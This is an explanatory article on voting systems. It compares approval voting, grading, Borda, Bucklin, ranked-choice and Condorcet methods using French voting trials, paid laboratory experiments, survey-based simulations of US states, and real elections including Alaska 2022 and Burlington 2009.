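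Hollande came first under every system, and only the order of the candidates below him changed. Bayrou and Mélenchon were so close on the longest scale that their order differs between two papers by the same team.

The distinction between "inclusive" and "exclusive" candidates depends partly on how many of their rivals' voters approved of them. Among people who had officially voted for somebody else, 33 per cent approved of Bayrou, 31 per cent of Mélenchon and 30 per cent of Hollande, but only 19 per cent approved of Sarkozy and 12 per cent of Le Pen. Sarkozy and Le Pen also had many low grades, fewer middling ones and more high ones, while grades for the inclusive candidates were spread more evenly. Sarkozy was the sitting president and led one of the two largest parties, so an exclusive candidate doesn't have to be on the political fringe.

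Hollande was an inclusive candidate who also did well in the official vote, which may be partly due to tactical voting. On the 0-to-20 scale, about 9 per cent of the weighted ballots came from people who had officially voted for a candidate other than the one they graded highest. Half of these votes went to Hollande. Bayrou and Mélenchon were less likely to reach the run-off, so their supporters had more reason to vote for someone else.

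### What a negative grade does

Le Pen came fifth on the scale from 0 to 2 but eighth on the equivalent scale from −1 to 1. In their paper on grading scales, Baujard and colleagues added one point to every grade on the second scale to compare the two. The average grade on that scale was then 0.82, against 0.56 on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Candidates | Change in average grade with the negative scale (per cent) |
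|---|---|
| Le Pen | −2.5 |
| Sarkozy | +6 |
| Bayrou, Hollande and Mélenchon | +21 to +35 |
| Joly and four less prominent candidates | +80 to +321 |

Part of the increase comes from blanks, which count as zero. Zero is the lowest grade on one scale and the middle grade on the other, so the negative scale helped candidates whom many people left ungraded. But blanks can't explain why the share of voters giving Joly the top grade rose from 8 to 20 per cent. Voters seem to have used positive grades to express support, and on the negative scale only the top grade was positive. They were also reluctant to give −1 to candidates they did not strongly reject. Le Pen and Sarkozy benefited little from this because many voters did reject them.

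The length of the scale made less difference. When the researchers grouped the grades from 0 to 20 into three equal bands, the overall distribution did not differ significantly from that on the scale from 0 to 2. They conclude that scales without negative grades give fairly similar results. Each scale was tried in only one town, so the comparison depends on the weighting to remove differences between the towns. Saint-Étienne also supplied only 374 valid graded ballots.

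### Volunteers with nothing at stake

Participants in all these trials were volunteers, and they differed from other voters. In 2012, about 6 per cent of the participants who revealed their official vote had chosen Le Pen, compared with 12.6 per cent of all voters at the same polling stations. Weighting the results to correct for such differences moved Sarkozy from fifth place on approvals, with 30 per cent, to second, with just over 40 per cent. Before weighting, Mélenchon had been second with 48 per cent.

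The weights correct the number of Le Pen voters in the sample, but not any differences between those who took part and those who did not. Fewer than 80 people represented all of Le Pen's supporters, and each counted about three times. If people loyal to one candidate are less interested in trying a system that lets them support several, the trials will overstate how many candidates voters would approve.

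The ballots also had no effect on who became president, so participants had little reason to exaggerate. This makes the grades more useful as a record of opinion but a poorer guide to a binding election, in which a Royal supporter might have refused to approve Bayrou to help Royal.

Candidates had also campaigned to win under the official system. In a 2022 introduction to the study of the 2012 election, Samuel Ferey points out that about 20 per cent of the vote can be enough to reach the French run-off, which rewards a candidate for dividing the electorate. Le Pen might have campaigned differently if she had needed approvals from other candidates' supporters. Baujard and colleagues therefore don't present their results as predictions of the outcome under another system. Researchers repeated such trials in 2017 and 2022, and Ferey looked forward to a comparison that would test whether the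 2012 findings hold up.

### Paying people according to the winner

*Voting for Compromises* (Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier, 2022) reports laboratory elections in which 5,820 people voted on how much money each of them would receive. The voters were in three groups, each with a different favourite option. Some elections also included an option that paid everyone the same, and some included one that paid more in total but unequally. Everyone could see all the payments, which are given here in points.

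| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's favourite | 95 | 55 | 45 | 195 |
| Group 2's favourite | 45 | 95 | 55 | 195 |
| Group 3's favourite | 55 | 45 | 95 | 195 |
| Equal payment | 65 | 65 | 65 | 195 |
| Larger total, benefiting two groups | 90 | 80 | 40 | 210 |
| Larger total, benefiting one group | 62 | 58 | 90 | 210 |

The equal payment is an extreme case of a low-variance candidate. It pays out the same total as each group's favourite, but every voter gets the same amount. In the simplest version of the experiment, it is everyone's second choice and would beat any group's favourite in a two-way vote by two groups to one.

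In the laboratory part of the study, 180 people in Cologne formed 30 electorates of six, with two voters from each group. A point was worth €0.20, so a voter's favourite paid €19 and the equal payment paid €13. Participants voted under plurality, approval and the Borda count without learning the results, and one election chosen at random determined their pay. The researchers set up four versions, which they called societies. The table shows the most frequent kind of winner in each society and its share of elections.

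| Options besides the groups' favourites | Plurality | Approval | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society 1: equal payment | A group's favourite, 61% | Equal payment, 74% | Equal payment, 97% |
| Society 2: larger total, benefiting two groups | A group's favourite, 67% | Larger total, 55% | A group's favourite, 62% |
| Society 3: equal payment, and larger total benefiting two groups | A group's favourite, 54% | Larger total, 58% | Equal payment, 65% |
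| Society 4: equal payment, and larger total benefiting one group | A group's favourite, 70% | Equal payment, 58% | Equal payment, 73% |

In Society 1, the equal payment won 38.9 per cent of elections under plurality, 74.2 per cent under approval and 96.7 per cent under the Borda count. Its average share of each voter's support rose much less, from 28 per cent under plurality to 34 per cent under approval and 35 per cent under Borda. These small increases won it many more elections because the three equal-sized groups split the rest of the support. If all six voters approve their own favourite, each favourite has two approvals, and the equal payment wins once three voters also approve it. If all six rank the options honestly under Borda, the equal payment gets 12 points and each favourite gets 8.

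If everyone had voted only for the option that paid them most, the equal payment would never have won under plurality. Some people voted for it because they valued fairness, and others may have done so to prevent a worse result. Participants also ranked the options in a task where honesty was their best strategy. In each society that offered the equal payment, between 11 and 13 per cent of participants ranked it above their most profitable option at least once.

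The other societies show that approval voting and the Borda count can favour different compromises. When the larger total benefited two groups, approval voting tended to choose it even if an equal payment was available, while the Borda count tended to choose the equal payment because the third group ranked the larger total last. When the larger total benefited only one group, both systems usually chose the equal payment.

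Whether all these winners count as compromises depends on what a compromise is. In Society 2, the option with the larger total left the third group with only 40 points, less than under any other option. That option would also lose two-way votes to the favourites of Groups 1 and 2 if people voted for whichever option paid them more. Approval voting chose it more often than the other systems did, which would please someone who wants the highest total but not someone who wants a winner nobody strongly dislikes.

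Larger online electorates gave similar results. In an election with 1,200 voters and the payments of Society 3, plurality chose a group's favourite, the Borda count chose the equal payment, and approval chose the option with the larger total. That option received 692 approvals, compared with 655 for the equal payment and at most 551 for any group's favourite. With the payments of Society 4, plurality again chose a group's favourite, while approval and the Borda count both chose the equal payment.

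The difference also appears when the three groups are unequal in size. In online electorates of 30, divided into groups of 8, 9 and 13 with the payments of Society 3, a group's favourite won 93 per cent of elections under plurality, 24 per cent under approval and 18 per cent under the Borda count.

Voters in the experiments knew exactly what each option would give them and everyone else, and a label such as "65 points for all" made a middling option easy to recognise. Real voters seldom know candidates so exactly, and real candidates carry no such labels. The experiments show that approval voting and the Borda count can help a middling option when people vote with money at stake, but the size of the effect depends on the payments and groups the researchers chose.

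### Ranked-choice voting in the paid experiments

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier estimated the ranked-choice results by counting the rankings from the honest-preference task, because nobody in these experiments voted under that system. In the electorates of six, the equal payment and the larger total won only 5 to 8 per cent of elections. In the electorates of 30 with equal groups, the equal payment won 11 per cent in Society 3 and 20 per cent in Society 4, and the larger total never won. Most people ranked their own group's favourite first, so the compromise options were usually eliminated before any second choices were counted.

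The researchers describe these outcomes as even more extreme than those under plurality voting. But the comparison is uneven, because the plurality figures come from actual votes, including votes by people who abandoned their favourite to support a compromise, while the ranked-choice figures assume that everyone ranked honestly. The compromises would also have had very few votes under plurality if everyone had voted honestly. In an actual ranked-choice election, some participants might have ranked the equal payment first for the same reasons they voted for it under plurality.

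## How moderate are the winners when electorates are simulated from survey data?

Simulations can take the spread of opinion from a survey, generate thousands of elections and record how far each winner is from the median voter. Voting trials cover a few towns and candidates, and the theorems about voters on a line assume a convenient spread of opinion. Two teams have run such simulations for every American state using the Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of more than 50,000 people. They disagree about how much more moderate the winners would be under a Condorcet method than under ranked-choice voting.

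### Four voters become the candidates

Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, asked what would happen if every state adopted Alaska's system, in which four candidates reach a ranked-choice general election. They simulated it as follows:

1. They divided a line from −0.5 to 0.5 into five equal stretches. Strong Democrats went in the leftmost one, and Democrats who were "not so strong" or only leaned towards the party went in the next. People who identified with neither party went in the middle, and Republicans filled the two stretches on the right in the same way.
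2. For each state, they placed 100,000 voters in these stretches in the proportions found by the survey, each at a random point within the stretch.
3. They picked four of the voters at random as candidates and had everyone rank the four by distance.
4. They found the winner under each system, measured the winner's distance from the median voter, and repeated the election 100,000 times.

In most states, the voters formed two large groups towards the ends of the line. Summarising a draft on the Election Law Blog, Foley reports that Condorcet winners were closer to the median voter in every state, and that the difference was much larger in polarised states. Ranked-choice voting often eliminated the most central candidate early, through a centre squeeze. Atkinson and colleagues concluded that ranked-choice voting does worst in the states where reformers recommend it as a cure for division.

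If voters honestly rank every candidate by distance from their own position, the median voter theorem already guarantees the direction of this result, and the simulation adds an estimate of the size of the gap. Such findings are part of the reason the political scientist Lee Drutman, who once wrote a book in favour of ranked-choice voting, came to doubt that it would cure polarisation, according to New America's *Can ranking candidates fix elections?* (2024).

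### Is a strong Democrat further left?

McCune and colleagues note that strength of party identification may be a poor measure of ideology. Someone on the far left may not identify as a strong Democrat because they think the party is too cautious, and someone who identifies with neither party may be a right-wing libertarian rather than a centrist. They therefore used a different survey question, in which people place themselves in one of seven categories from "very liberal" to "very conservative". Few people chose "somewhat liberal" or "somewhat conservative", so the distribution of voters in most states had three peaks, at liberal, middle-of-the-road and conservative.

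The team also made a more polarised, two-peaked version by moving middle-of-the-road voters towards the party they identified with. The details are debatable, because those who only leaned Democratic moved further, to "liberal", than "not so strong" Democrats, who moved to "somewhat liberal".

With four candidates and complete ballots, the two-peaked version gives gaps much like those Atkinson and colleagues found. In Alaska, the average ranked-choice winner is 0.132 from the median voter and the average Condorcet winner 0.097, so the ranked-choice winner is 36 per cent further away. In the three-peaked version, the distances are 0.064 and 0.057, so the ranked-choice winner is only 12 per cent further away. The winner's distance from the median in Alaska therefore depends more on where the researchers put middle-of-the-road voters than on which of the two systems counts the ballots.

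Across all the states, the gap is 41 per cent with two peaks and 30 per cent with three. In the two-peaked version, the average difference is only 0.041, less than a third of the width of a category such as "somewhat liberal". But this average could conceal some elections in which one system chose a much more extreme winner.

The survey question about ideology is closer to what people mean by "moderate", but the one about party loyalty may better predict how people fill in a ballot, so neither is clearly the right one to use. For example, a strong Republican with moderate policy views may still refuse to rank a Democrat.

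Much of the gap also comes from having four candidates instead of three. With three, the gap in Alaska's two-peaked electorate is only 14 per cent. A fourth candidate makes it more likely that someone stands near the median voter, and a Condorcet method always elects that person when ballots are complete. The average distance of its winners in Alaska falls from 0.118 to 0.097, while that of ranked-choice winners barely changes, from 0.134 to 0.132.

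### Six models of how people vote

Real voters leave candidates unranked, stay at home and misjudge where candidates stand. McCune and colleagues added these habits separately and then together, and simulated 100,000 elections per state under each of six models. With four candidates, the models work as follows:

- **Ideal.** Everyone votes, ranks all the candidates and knows exactly where they stand.
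- **Truncation by distance.** Voters leave out candidates more than 0.26 away from them. The team chose this cutoff so that about a third of voters rank only one candidate, as in real American ranked-choice elections without a dominant candidate.
- **Random truncation.** Each voter has a 34 per cent chance of ranking only one candidate and a 20 per cent chance of ranking only two, whatever the candidates' positions.
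- **Abstention.** People vote only if some candidate is within 0.14 of them, which gives a turnout of just over 70 per cent in most states.
- **Uncertainty.** Each voter misjudges each candidate's position by a random amount of up to 0.14 in either direction.
- **Combined.** Voters truncate by distance, abstain and misjudge candidates. The team calls this model "most realistic", but only as shorthand for including all three features.

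The truncation rates come from the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, which covers about 4,000 real ranked-ballot elections. The uncertainty figure of 0.14 is an assumption, which the team chose so that a voter could mistake a somewhat conservative candidate for a centrist but not for a liberal.

The table shows results for four candidates and two-peaked electorates. The gap is how much further from the median voter ranked-choice winners are than Condorcet winners, on average, as a percentage.

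| Model | Condorcet winner's distance, all states | Ranked-choice winner's distance, all states | Gap, all states | Gap, Alaska | Gap, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.101 | 0.142 | 41% | 36% | 41% |
| Truncation by distance | 0.144 | 0.148 | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Random truncation | 0.129 | 0.152 | 18% | 15% | 16% |
| Abstention | 0.140 | 0.182 | 30% | 27% | 39% |
| Uncertainty | 0.101 | 0.141 | 40% | 34% | 40% |
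| Combined | 0.173 | 0.183 | 6% | 23% | 8% |

Uncertainty changes about 55 per cent of the ballots but hardly affects the averages, because voters' errors are independent and largely cancel out. The model can't represent a mistake that many voters share, such as a false belief that a centrist is a radical.

Abstention makes the winners under both systems more extreme. If no candidate stands near the centre, many central voters stay at home. The Condorcet winner is then the favourite of the median person who votes, and that person may be some way from the median of the whole electorate.

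In the combined model, the gap nearly disappears in most states, but almost two-thirds of it remains in Alaska, the one state that uses this four-candidate system. With only three candidates, the gap can grow. In Michigan's two-peaked electorate, it rises from 16 per cent in the ideal model to 19 per cent in the combined one. The claim that realistic voting removes the advantage of Condorcet methods therefore holds mainly for four-candidate elections.

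Ranked-choice voting and a Condorcet method can elect different people even when their winners are similarly moderate on average. In Michigan's three-peaked electorate under the combined model, they choose different winners in about 35 per cent of four-candidate elections. Ranked-choice voting elects more middle-of-the-road or somewhat liberal winners, and fewer somewhat conservative ones, than the Condorcet method does. The ranked-choice winners are slightly closer to the median voter on average.

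### Why unranked candidates cost the centre most

Truncation closes the gap mainly by making Condorcet winners more extreme, while ranked-choice winners hardly change. The 100-voter example shows why. Centre beats Left by 60 to 40 because all 35 of Right's supporters rank Centre second. If some of them rank only Right, their ballots don't count for either candidate in the comparison between Centre and Left. Centre stays ahead of Left only if at least 16 of Right's supporters rank Centre second, and ahead of Right only if at least 11 of Left's supporters do. If all 100 voters rank only their favourite, Left wins every two-way count, and a Condorcet method elects the same candidate as plurality voting.

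Ranked-choice voting never counts the second choices of Left's and Right's supporters, so when those voters truncate their ballots, Centre loses support only under the Condorcet method. In these simulations, truncation moves the average Condorcet winner much further than the average ranked-choice winner. This contrasts with Atkinson's argument, in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *‘Spoiler’ Alert*, that small changes in voter behaviour can have a big impact under ranked-choice voting in a way that isn't true of other systems, though that may be so for close eliminations.

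The result also depends on which voters leave candidates off their ballots. With a cutoff of 0.26, a candidate at the exact centre of the line is too far away for every "very liberal" voter and about two-thirds of "liberal" ones, and the same is true on the right. These voters rank the centrist only if the centrist is their favourite. Otherwise, their ballots don't help the centrist against the candidate they like least. Random truncation removes second choices from voters all along the line, so more voters in the outer camps still rank the centrist, and a gap of 18 per cent remains.

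Truncation by distance has less effect in three-candidate elections, where the cutoff is 0.37 and a central candidate loses only the voters near the ends of the line. In Michigan, it raises the average distance of Condorcet winners from 0.158 to 0.167 with three candidates, but from 0.134 to 0.201 with four.

A fixed cutoff probably exaggerates the damage. McCune and colleagues describe a voter at −0.5 facing candidates at −0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Under the cutoff, the voter ranks only the first, but a real voter might dislike the third enough to rank the second as well. Random truncation has the opposite weakness, since it assumes a voter is as likely to leave out a close ally as a bitter opponent. The team knows of no thorough study of why voters cast short ballots, so a gap anywhere between the two results, 3 and 18 per cent, seems possible even without accounting for abstention.

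### Plurality, Borda and Bucklin

McCune and colleagues also simulated plurality voting, the Borda count and Bucklin voting. Under Bucklin voting, officials count first choices, and a candidate with a majority wins. If nobody has one, they add second choices, then third choices, and so on, until at least one candidate's total reaches a majority of the ballots. The candidate with the highest total then wins. In the 100-voter example, nobody has a majority of first choices. Adding second choices gives Centre 100, Right 52 and Left 48, so Centre wins.

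The next table gives the average distance from the median voter across all states, again with four candidates and two-peaked electorates.

| System | Ideal | Truncation by distance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality voting | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.203 |
| Ranked-choice voting | 0.142 | 0.148 | 0.183 |
| Borda count | 0.122 | 0.157 | 0.166 |
| Bucklin voting | 0.105 | 0.137 | 0.163 |
| Condorcet method | 0.101 | 0.144 | 0.173 |

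Plurality voting produces the most extreme winners in all three columns. Its winners are 39 per cent further from the median voter than ranked-choice winners in the ideal model, but only 11 per cent further in the combined model. Replacing plurality with the best system in the combined column would bring the average winner only 0.04 closer to the median voter.

In the combined model, Bucklin voting has the most moderate winners in 29 states and the Borda count in 21, with the District of Columbia counted as a state. Ranked-choice voting comes first only in Vermont, and the Condorcet method doesn't come first in any state. But this order changes with the model's assumptions. With truncation alone, the Borda count does worse than ranked-choice voting. With three-peaked electorates, the combined model's averages are practically tied, at 0.130 for Borda, 0.133 for the Condorcet method and 0.134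 for Bucklin. The models also assume that people vote honestly and that candidates don't adapt to the voting system.

Neither team simulated approval voting, and the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy doesn't list it among the systems in its wider study. The most similar system in these results is Bucklin voting. A candidate's second-round total under Bucklin is the number of approvals they would get if voters approved only their first two choices. But many American voters seem to mark only one candidate on an approval ballot, so Bucklin's good results are weak evidence of how approval voting works in practice.

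### Do random voters make realistic candidates?

Drawing candidates at random from the electorate makes voting systems easier to compare, but in real elections parties, donors and primary voters help choose the candidates. In *Robust Electoral Competition*, Atkinson and Ganz compared the ideology of members of the US House of Representatives with that of the average voter in their districts. For each step a district's average lay to the left or right, its member lay 1.66 steps in the same direction in the Congress that began in 2009, and 2.06 in the one that began in 2023. The two measures use different scales, so the 2.06 figure doesn't mean that members are twice as extreme as their voters. But the increase suggests that members have moved away from the centre faster than voters have.

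If real candidates are more extreme than random voters, a typical election has fewer centrists for any system to elect. But a centrist who did run would lose fewer first-choice votes to the rivals on either side, because those rivals would be further from the centre. The simulations may therefore overstate or understate the gap between the two systems.

Defenders of ranked-choice voting have criticised the simulation by Atkinson and colleagues more sharply. In *Shaky political "science" misses mark on ranked choice voting*, Hill (2025) and his co-author Paul Haughey object that ranked-choice voting elects the Condorcet winner in only 60 per cent of the simulated elections, but in 99 per cent of real ones. The objection is serious, and it also applies to McCune and colleagues, whose combined model has the two systems disagreeing in about a third of Michigan elections. When the candidates are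 four random voters with equal prominence and no record in office, the contests are evidently much closer and more confusing than most real elections.

The figure from real elections is also a limited test. The candidates chose to run under ranked-choice voting, and a centrist who expected to be eliminated early may have stayed out. The ballots also record only the rankings that voters chose to give. Hill also misstates the simulation's result by saying it shows that ranked-choice voting increases polarisation. Atkinson and colleagues compared ranked-choice voting with other ways of counting ranked ballots and found that its winners were further from the median voter.

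### Would voters rank more candidates under a Condorcet method?

The truncation rates in the simulations come from elections in which voters expected a ranked-choice count. If a Condorcet method led voters to rank everyone, the ideal model would be the better guide. McCune and colleagues see no strong reason to expect this, because many voters already leave candidates out under ranked-choice voting, even though they gain nothing by doing so.

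Voters might rank candidates differently under a Condorcet method, however. In ranked-choice voting, people whose favourite reaches the final round lose nothing by ranking only that candidate, because their second choices are never counted. A Condorcet method does count them, and they can decide whether a centrist beats the candidate those voters most dislike. Voters who understood this would have more reason to rank the centrist, though voters may not study counting rules closely.

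Candidates might push in the other direction by discouraging their supporters from ranking a rival. In Alaska's 2022 special House election, the Democrat Mary Peltola won although the Republican Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner. McCune and colleagues calculate that if about 8,500 more supporters of the other Republican, Sarah Palin, had ranked only her, Peltola would have become the Condorcet winner. Under a Condorcet method, both Palin and Peltola would therefore have had a motive to discourage their supporters from ranking Begich. Leaving him off would have been a bad choice for Palin's supporters, because it would have helped Peltola more than Palin. Palin did ask her supporters to rank only her, but only 36 per cent did so.

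Foley still favours a Condorcet method for Alaska. In *Bracket Voting*, Foley (2026) proposes keeping the ranked ballot but using it to decide two semi-finals and a final. The first-placed candidate in the preliminary election would meet the fourth, and the second would meet the third. In each contest, the candidate ranked higher on more ballots would win. A Condorcet winner would therefore win both their semi-final and the final. Foley's main argument is that electing anyone else overrides a majority who preferred the Condorcet winner. That argument doesn't depend on how moderate the winners are in a simulation.

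Bracket voting uses the same two-way counts as other Condorcet methods, so truncation could affect it in the same way. Suppose the 100-voter example also has a fourth candidate with almost no support, and 60 per cent of Left's and Right's supporters rank only their favourite. Centre would beat Right by 41 to 35 in one semi-final, and Left would beat the fourth candidate in the other. Left would then beat Centre by 40 to 39 in the final.

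## What have real ranked-choice and approval elections shown?

Alaska publishes an anonymous record of the ballots in its ranked-choice elections, so anyone can recount them under other rules. In the first of these elections, in August 2022, the Condorcet winner lost.

### Alaska, August 2022

The special election filled Alaska's only seat in the US House after Don Young died. About 190,000 people voted, according to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026). Four candidates qualified through an open primary, but the independent Al Gross withdrew, leaving the Democrat Mary Peltola and two Republicans, Nick Begich and the former governor Sarah Palin. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) places Palin to the right of Begich.

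Peltola had 39.7 per cent of first choices, Palin 30.9 and Begich 27.8, with the rest going to write-in candidates. Begich was eliminated before the final round. Of his 53,810 ballots, 27,053 moved to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola, while 11,290 ranked neither. Peltola beat Palin by 51.5 per cent to 48.5.

*A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) uses the ballots to work out the results of all three two-way contests.

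| Contest | Votes | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Begich against Peltola | 87,859 to 79,451 | 52.5 to 47.5 |
| Begich against Palin | 101,217 to 63,618 | 61.4 to 38.6 |
| Peltola against Palin | 91,266 to 86,026 | 51.5 to 48.5 |

Begich's majority over Peltola leaves out 21,272 people who ranked only Palin. Peltola would have needed about 70 per cent of them to overtake Begich. That seems unlikely, because 90 per cent of the Palin supporters who ranked a second candidate chose Begich.

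The ballots also fit the view that Begich stood between his two rivals. Only 4 per cent of voters ranked both Palin and Peltola and left Begich last. About a third left Palin last in this way, and another third left Peltola last. Begich was thus broadly acceptable as well as the Condorcet winner, though he was "moderate" only relative to these two rivals. Volić, Schultz and McCune, three mathematicians who support ranked-choice voting, point out that Peltola held some positions that would count as conservative outside Alaska.

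They credit Peltola's victory to the second choices she won from Begich's supporters. She needed about 10,200 of these to beat Palin. But appealing to more of Palin's supporters could have lost her the seat. Graham-Squire and McCune show that if 6,000 people who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated instead of Begich, and Begich would then have beaten Peltola.

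Palin's supporters could also have stopped Peltola. If 2,582 of the 34,049 people who ranked Palin first and Begich second had swapped the two, Begich would have reached the final round and beaten Peltola.

Begich would probably have lost under Alaska's old system as well. The parties then held separate primaries, and Palin had 52 per cent of the first choices that went to the two Republicans. If only those voters had voted in a Republican primary, Palin would have won the nomination and then lost to Peltola on these ballots. But the old Republican primary was also open to voters with no party registration, and Begich would have won it if about one in eight of the Peltola supporters who ranked a Republican had joined in. A single plurality vote among all three candidates would also have elected Peltola.

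Three months later, the same three candidates ran in the regular election, along with a Libertarian. Begich was eliminated before Palin, and Peltola beat Palin in the final round, but this time Peltola was the Condorcet winner. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) compares the two sets of ballots. The share of Peltola's supporters who ranked Begich above Palin fell from 62 to 42 per cent, and the share of Begich's supporters who ranked Peltola above Palin fell from 29 to 12 per cent. Many voters had stopped ranking anyone from the other party, and Begich lost much of the cross-party support that had made him the Condorcet winner in August. He won the seat from Peltola in 2024.

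### Burlington, 2009

The other well-known American failure is the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Bob Kiss of the Progressive Party beat the Republican Kurt Wright by 4,313 to 4,061 in the final round, after the Democrat Andy Montroll was eliminated in third place. But on the same ballots, voters preferred Montroll to Kiss by 4,064 to 3,476 and to Wright by 4,597 to 3,664.

Wright had led on first choices, so a plurality count of these ballots would have elected a candidate who lost head to head against both of his main rivals. Ranked-choice voting at least avoided that, but many in the city were unhappy with the outcome, and in 2010 Burlington's voters repealed the system by 52 per cent to 48.

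### How often does ranked-choice voting miss the Condorcet winner?

Graham-Squire and McCune's *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) covers 182 American elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. The only two known failures among them are Alaska and Burlington (1.1 per cent). *BallotRank* (2026) covers 538 American elections and also mentions two failures (0.4 per cent).

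Volić and colleagues put cases like Alaska's at under 1 per cent of about 2,000 political elections from the United States, Australia and Scotland, the largest collection studied. The collection includes elections in which one candidate had a majority of first choices, which makes failures look rarer because such a candidate is always the Condorcet winner and always wins under ranked-choice voting. Most of the Scottish contests filled three or four seats, and the researchers recounted the ballots as if there had been only one. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, which ran the study, concludes that the choice between ranked-choice voting and a Condorcet method "will make little practical difference".

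Plurality voting misses the Condorcet winner more often than ranked-choice voting does, because with three candidates it also fails when that candidate has the second-most first choices. This happened among the last three candidates for a seat on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors in 2020.

| Candidate | First choices with three left | Two-way contests |
|---|---|---|
| Melgar | 11,652 | Beats Engardio 18,561 to 16,370, and Nguyen 16,889 to 14,171 |
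| Engardio | 14,119 | Beats Nguyen 18,169 to 16,563 |
| Nguyen | 10,855 | Loses both |

Engardio would have won a plurality vote among these three. Ranked-choice voting eliminated Nguyen and elected Melgar, the Condorcet winner.

Volić and colleagues report that plurality voting produced a spoiler, a losing candidate whose removal would change the winner, up to 15 times as often as ranked-choice voting. They also report that ranked-choice voting picked "strong" candidates, meaning those with many first choices and broad support outside their own base, up to 18 times more often than plurality voting did.

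The second ratio can't describe elections in general. If it did, plurality voting would elect a strong candidate less than 6 per cent of the time, even though the two systems choose the same person whenever somebody has a majority of first choices. The ratio is also the most favourable of several comparisons, as the words "up to" indicate. The direction of the finding is credible, but we can't infer much from the ratio about how many elections would have ended differently.

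### Do weak or widely disliked candidates win?

A "weak" winner can mean several things. Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, which presents results from the same study, calls a winner "fringe" if their Borda score is below a certain percentage of the highest score, and tests nine cut-offs. This measure depends on how voters ranked the candidate, so a radical with many second places would not count as fringe. The Fulcrum's *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting* reports that Condorcet methods were best at avoiding fringe winners.

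McCune and Wilson took real ranked-choice ballots, ran each count until three candidates remained, and checked whether the eventual winner was the weakest of the three by several definitions. Many ballots ranked only one of the three, so the researchers filled in the missing places in the same proportions as on complete ballots with the same first choice. The table shows how many winners had the lowest Borda score, the fewest first and second places combined, or the most last places. The middle column leaves out winners with a majority of first choices.

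| Elections | Lowest Borda score | Fewest first and second places, no majority | Most last places |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (401) | 1 | 9 | 11 (2.7%) |
| Australia (325) | 1 | 11 | 19 (5.8%) |
| Scotland (1,128) | 17 | 62 | 101 (9.0%) |
| Scotland, one candidate per party (1,128) | 16 | 37 | 38 (3.4%) |

The last column comes closest to showing how often a widely disliked candidate wins. Such winners are uncommon, especially in the United States. The high Scottish figure largely disappears when the researchers keep only one candidate from each party, which makes the contests more like single-seat elections.

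On complete ballots, the candidate with the most last places is also the one with the fewest first and second places combined. The gap between the last two columns therefore consists of winners who had both a majority of first choices and the most last places, eight in Australia and two in the United States. These candidates were polarising, but they would also have won under plurality voting and any Condorcet method. Only a rule that gives weight to second places or to dislike could have elected someone else.

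The numbers depend partly on how the researchers filled in ballots that didn't rank every candidate. When the ballots were left as cast, only two American winners and no Australian ones had the lowest total under Bucklin voting, a measure much like the one in the middle column. One was Robin Worlobah in Minneapolis, whose race had no Condorcet winner. The other won a council seat in Moab, Utah, in 2021 through what McCune and Wilson call a centre squeeze. They give the same explanation for a weak winner in the 2021 mayoral race in Hunters Hill, near Sydney.

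### Why a low failure rate doesn't settle the matter

When an election has only one or two serious candidates, as many do, almost any system will choose the Condorcet winner. Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023) studied 521 single-seat elections and found that counting methods disagree more often as an election gets closer to a tie. An average over all elections therefore understates the risk of failure in a close three-way race. The average is also uncertain, since two failures in 182 elections could plausibly reflect an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 4 per cent.

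The ballots also include only the candidates who ran. Suppose that in 20 out of 100 districts, a centrist would be the Condorcet winner but would lose under ranked-choice voting because of a centre squeeze. If 18 of these centrists foresee this and don't run, ranked-choice voting may well elect the Condorcet winner among the remaining candidates in those 18 districts. Researchers could then find only two failures in the 100 elections, rather than 20.

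Nobody knows how many such people there are. Plurality voting also keeps some moderates out, so ranked-choice voting could bring more moderates into politics than plurality does while still discouraging some who would run under a Condorcet method. To find out, researchers need to compare the politicians elected before and after a reform, or in places with and without one.

### Did winners become more moderate after reform?

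The political scientists Benjamin Reilly, David Lublin and Glenn Wright concluded that Alaska's 2022 elections had produced generally more moderate results than the old rules would have. But Alaska introduced ranked-choice voting for the general election at the same time as it replaced party primaries with an open primary that sends four candidates to the general election.

Senator Lisa Murkowski's re-election in 2022 suggests that the primary mattered more than the ranked-choice count. Murkowski is a moderate Republican who had voted to convict Donald Trump at his second impeachment trial. In 2010 she lost her party's primary and kept her seat only through a write-in campaign. In 2022 she didn't need to win a Republican primary, and in the general election she led Kelly Tshibaka, whom Trump had endorsed, by 43.4 per cent to 42.6 on first choices. Transfers widened her lead to 53.7 against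 46.3, but a plurality count of the same first choices would also have elected her.

Maine kept its party primaries, so it offers a cleaner test of ranking. The Electoral Reform Research Group's *Insights from Maine and Other States Brief* compares competitive 2020 federal elections in Maine with others held under plurality or run-off rules. Maine's elections were more open to new parties and candidates, and one candidate broke the national pattern of ideological polarisation. But the comparison covers only 12 elections, so one unusual politician is weak evidence that the voting system had an effect.

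Evidence from cities is less encouraging for reformers. The political scientist Arjun Vishwanath compared American cities that adopted ranked-choice voting with others that did not, and found little sign that it brought representation closer to the median voter's views. Such an effect may be hard to detect in city elections, since many are officially non-partisan and one party dominates many cities.

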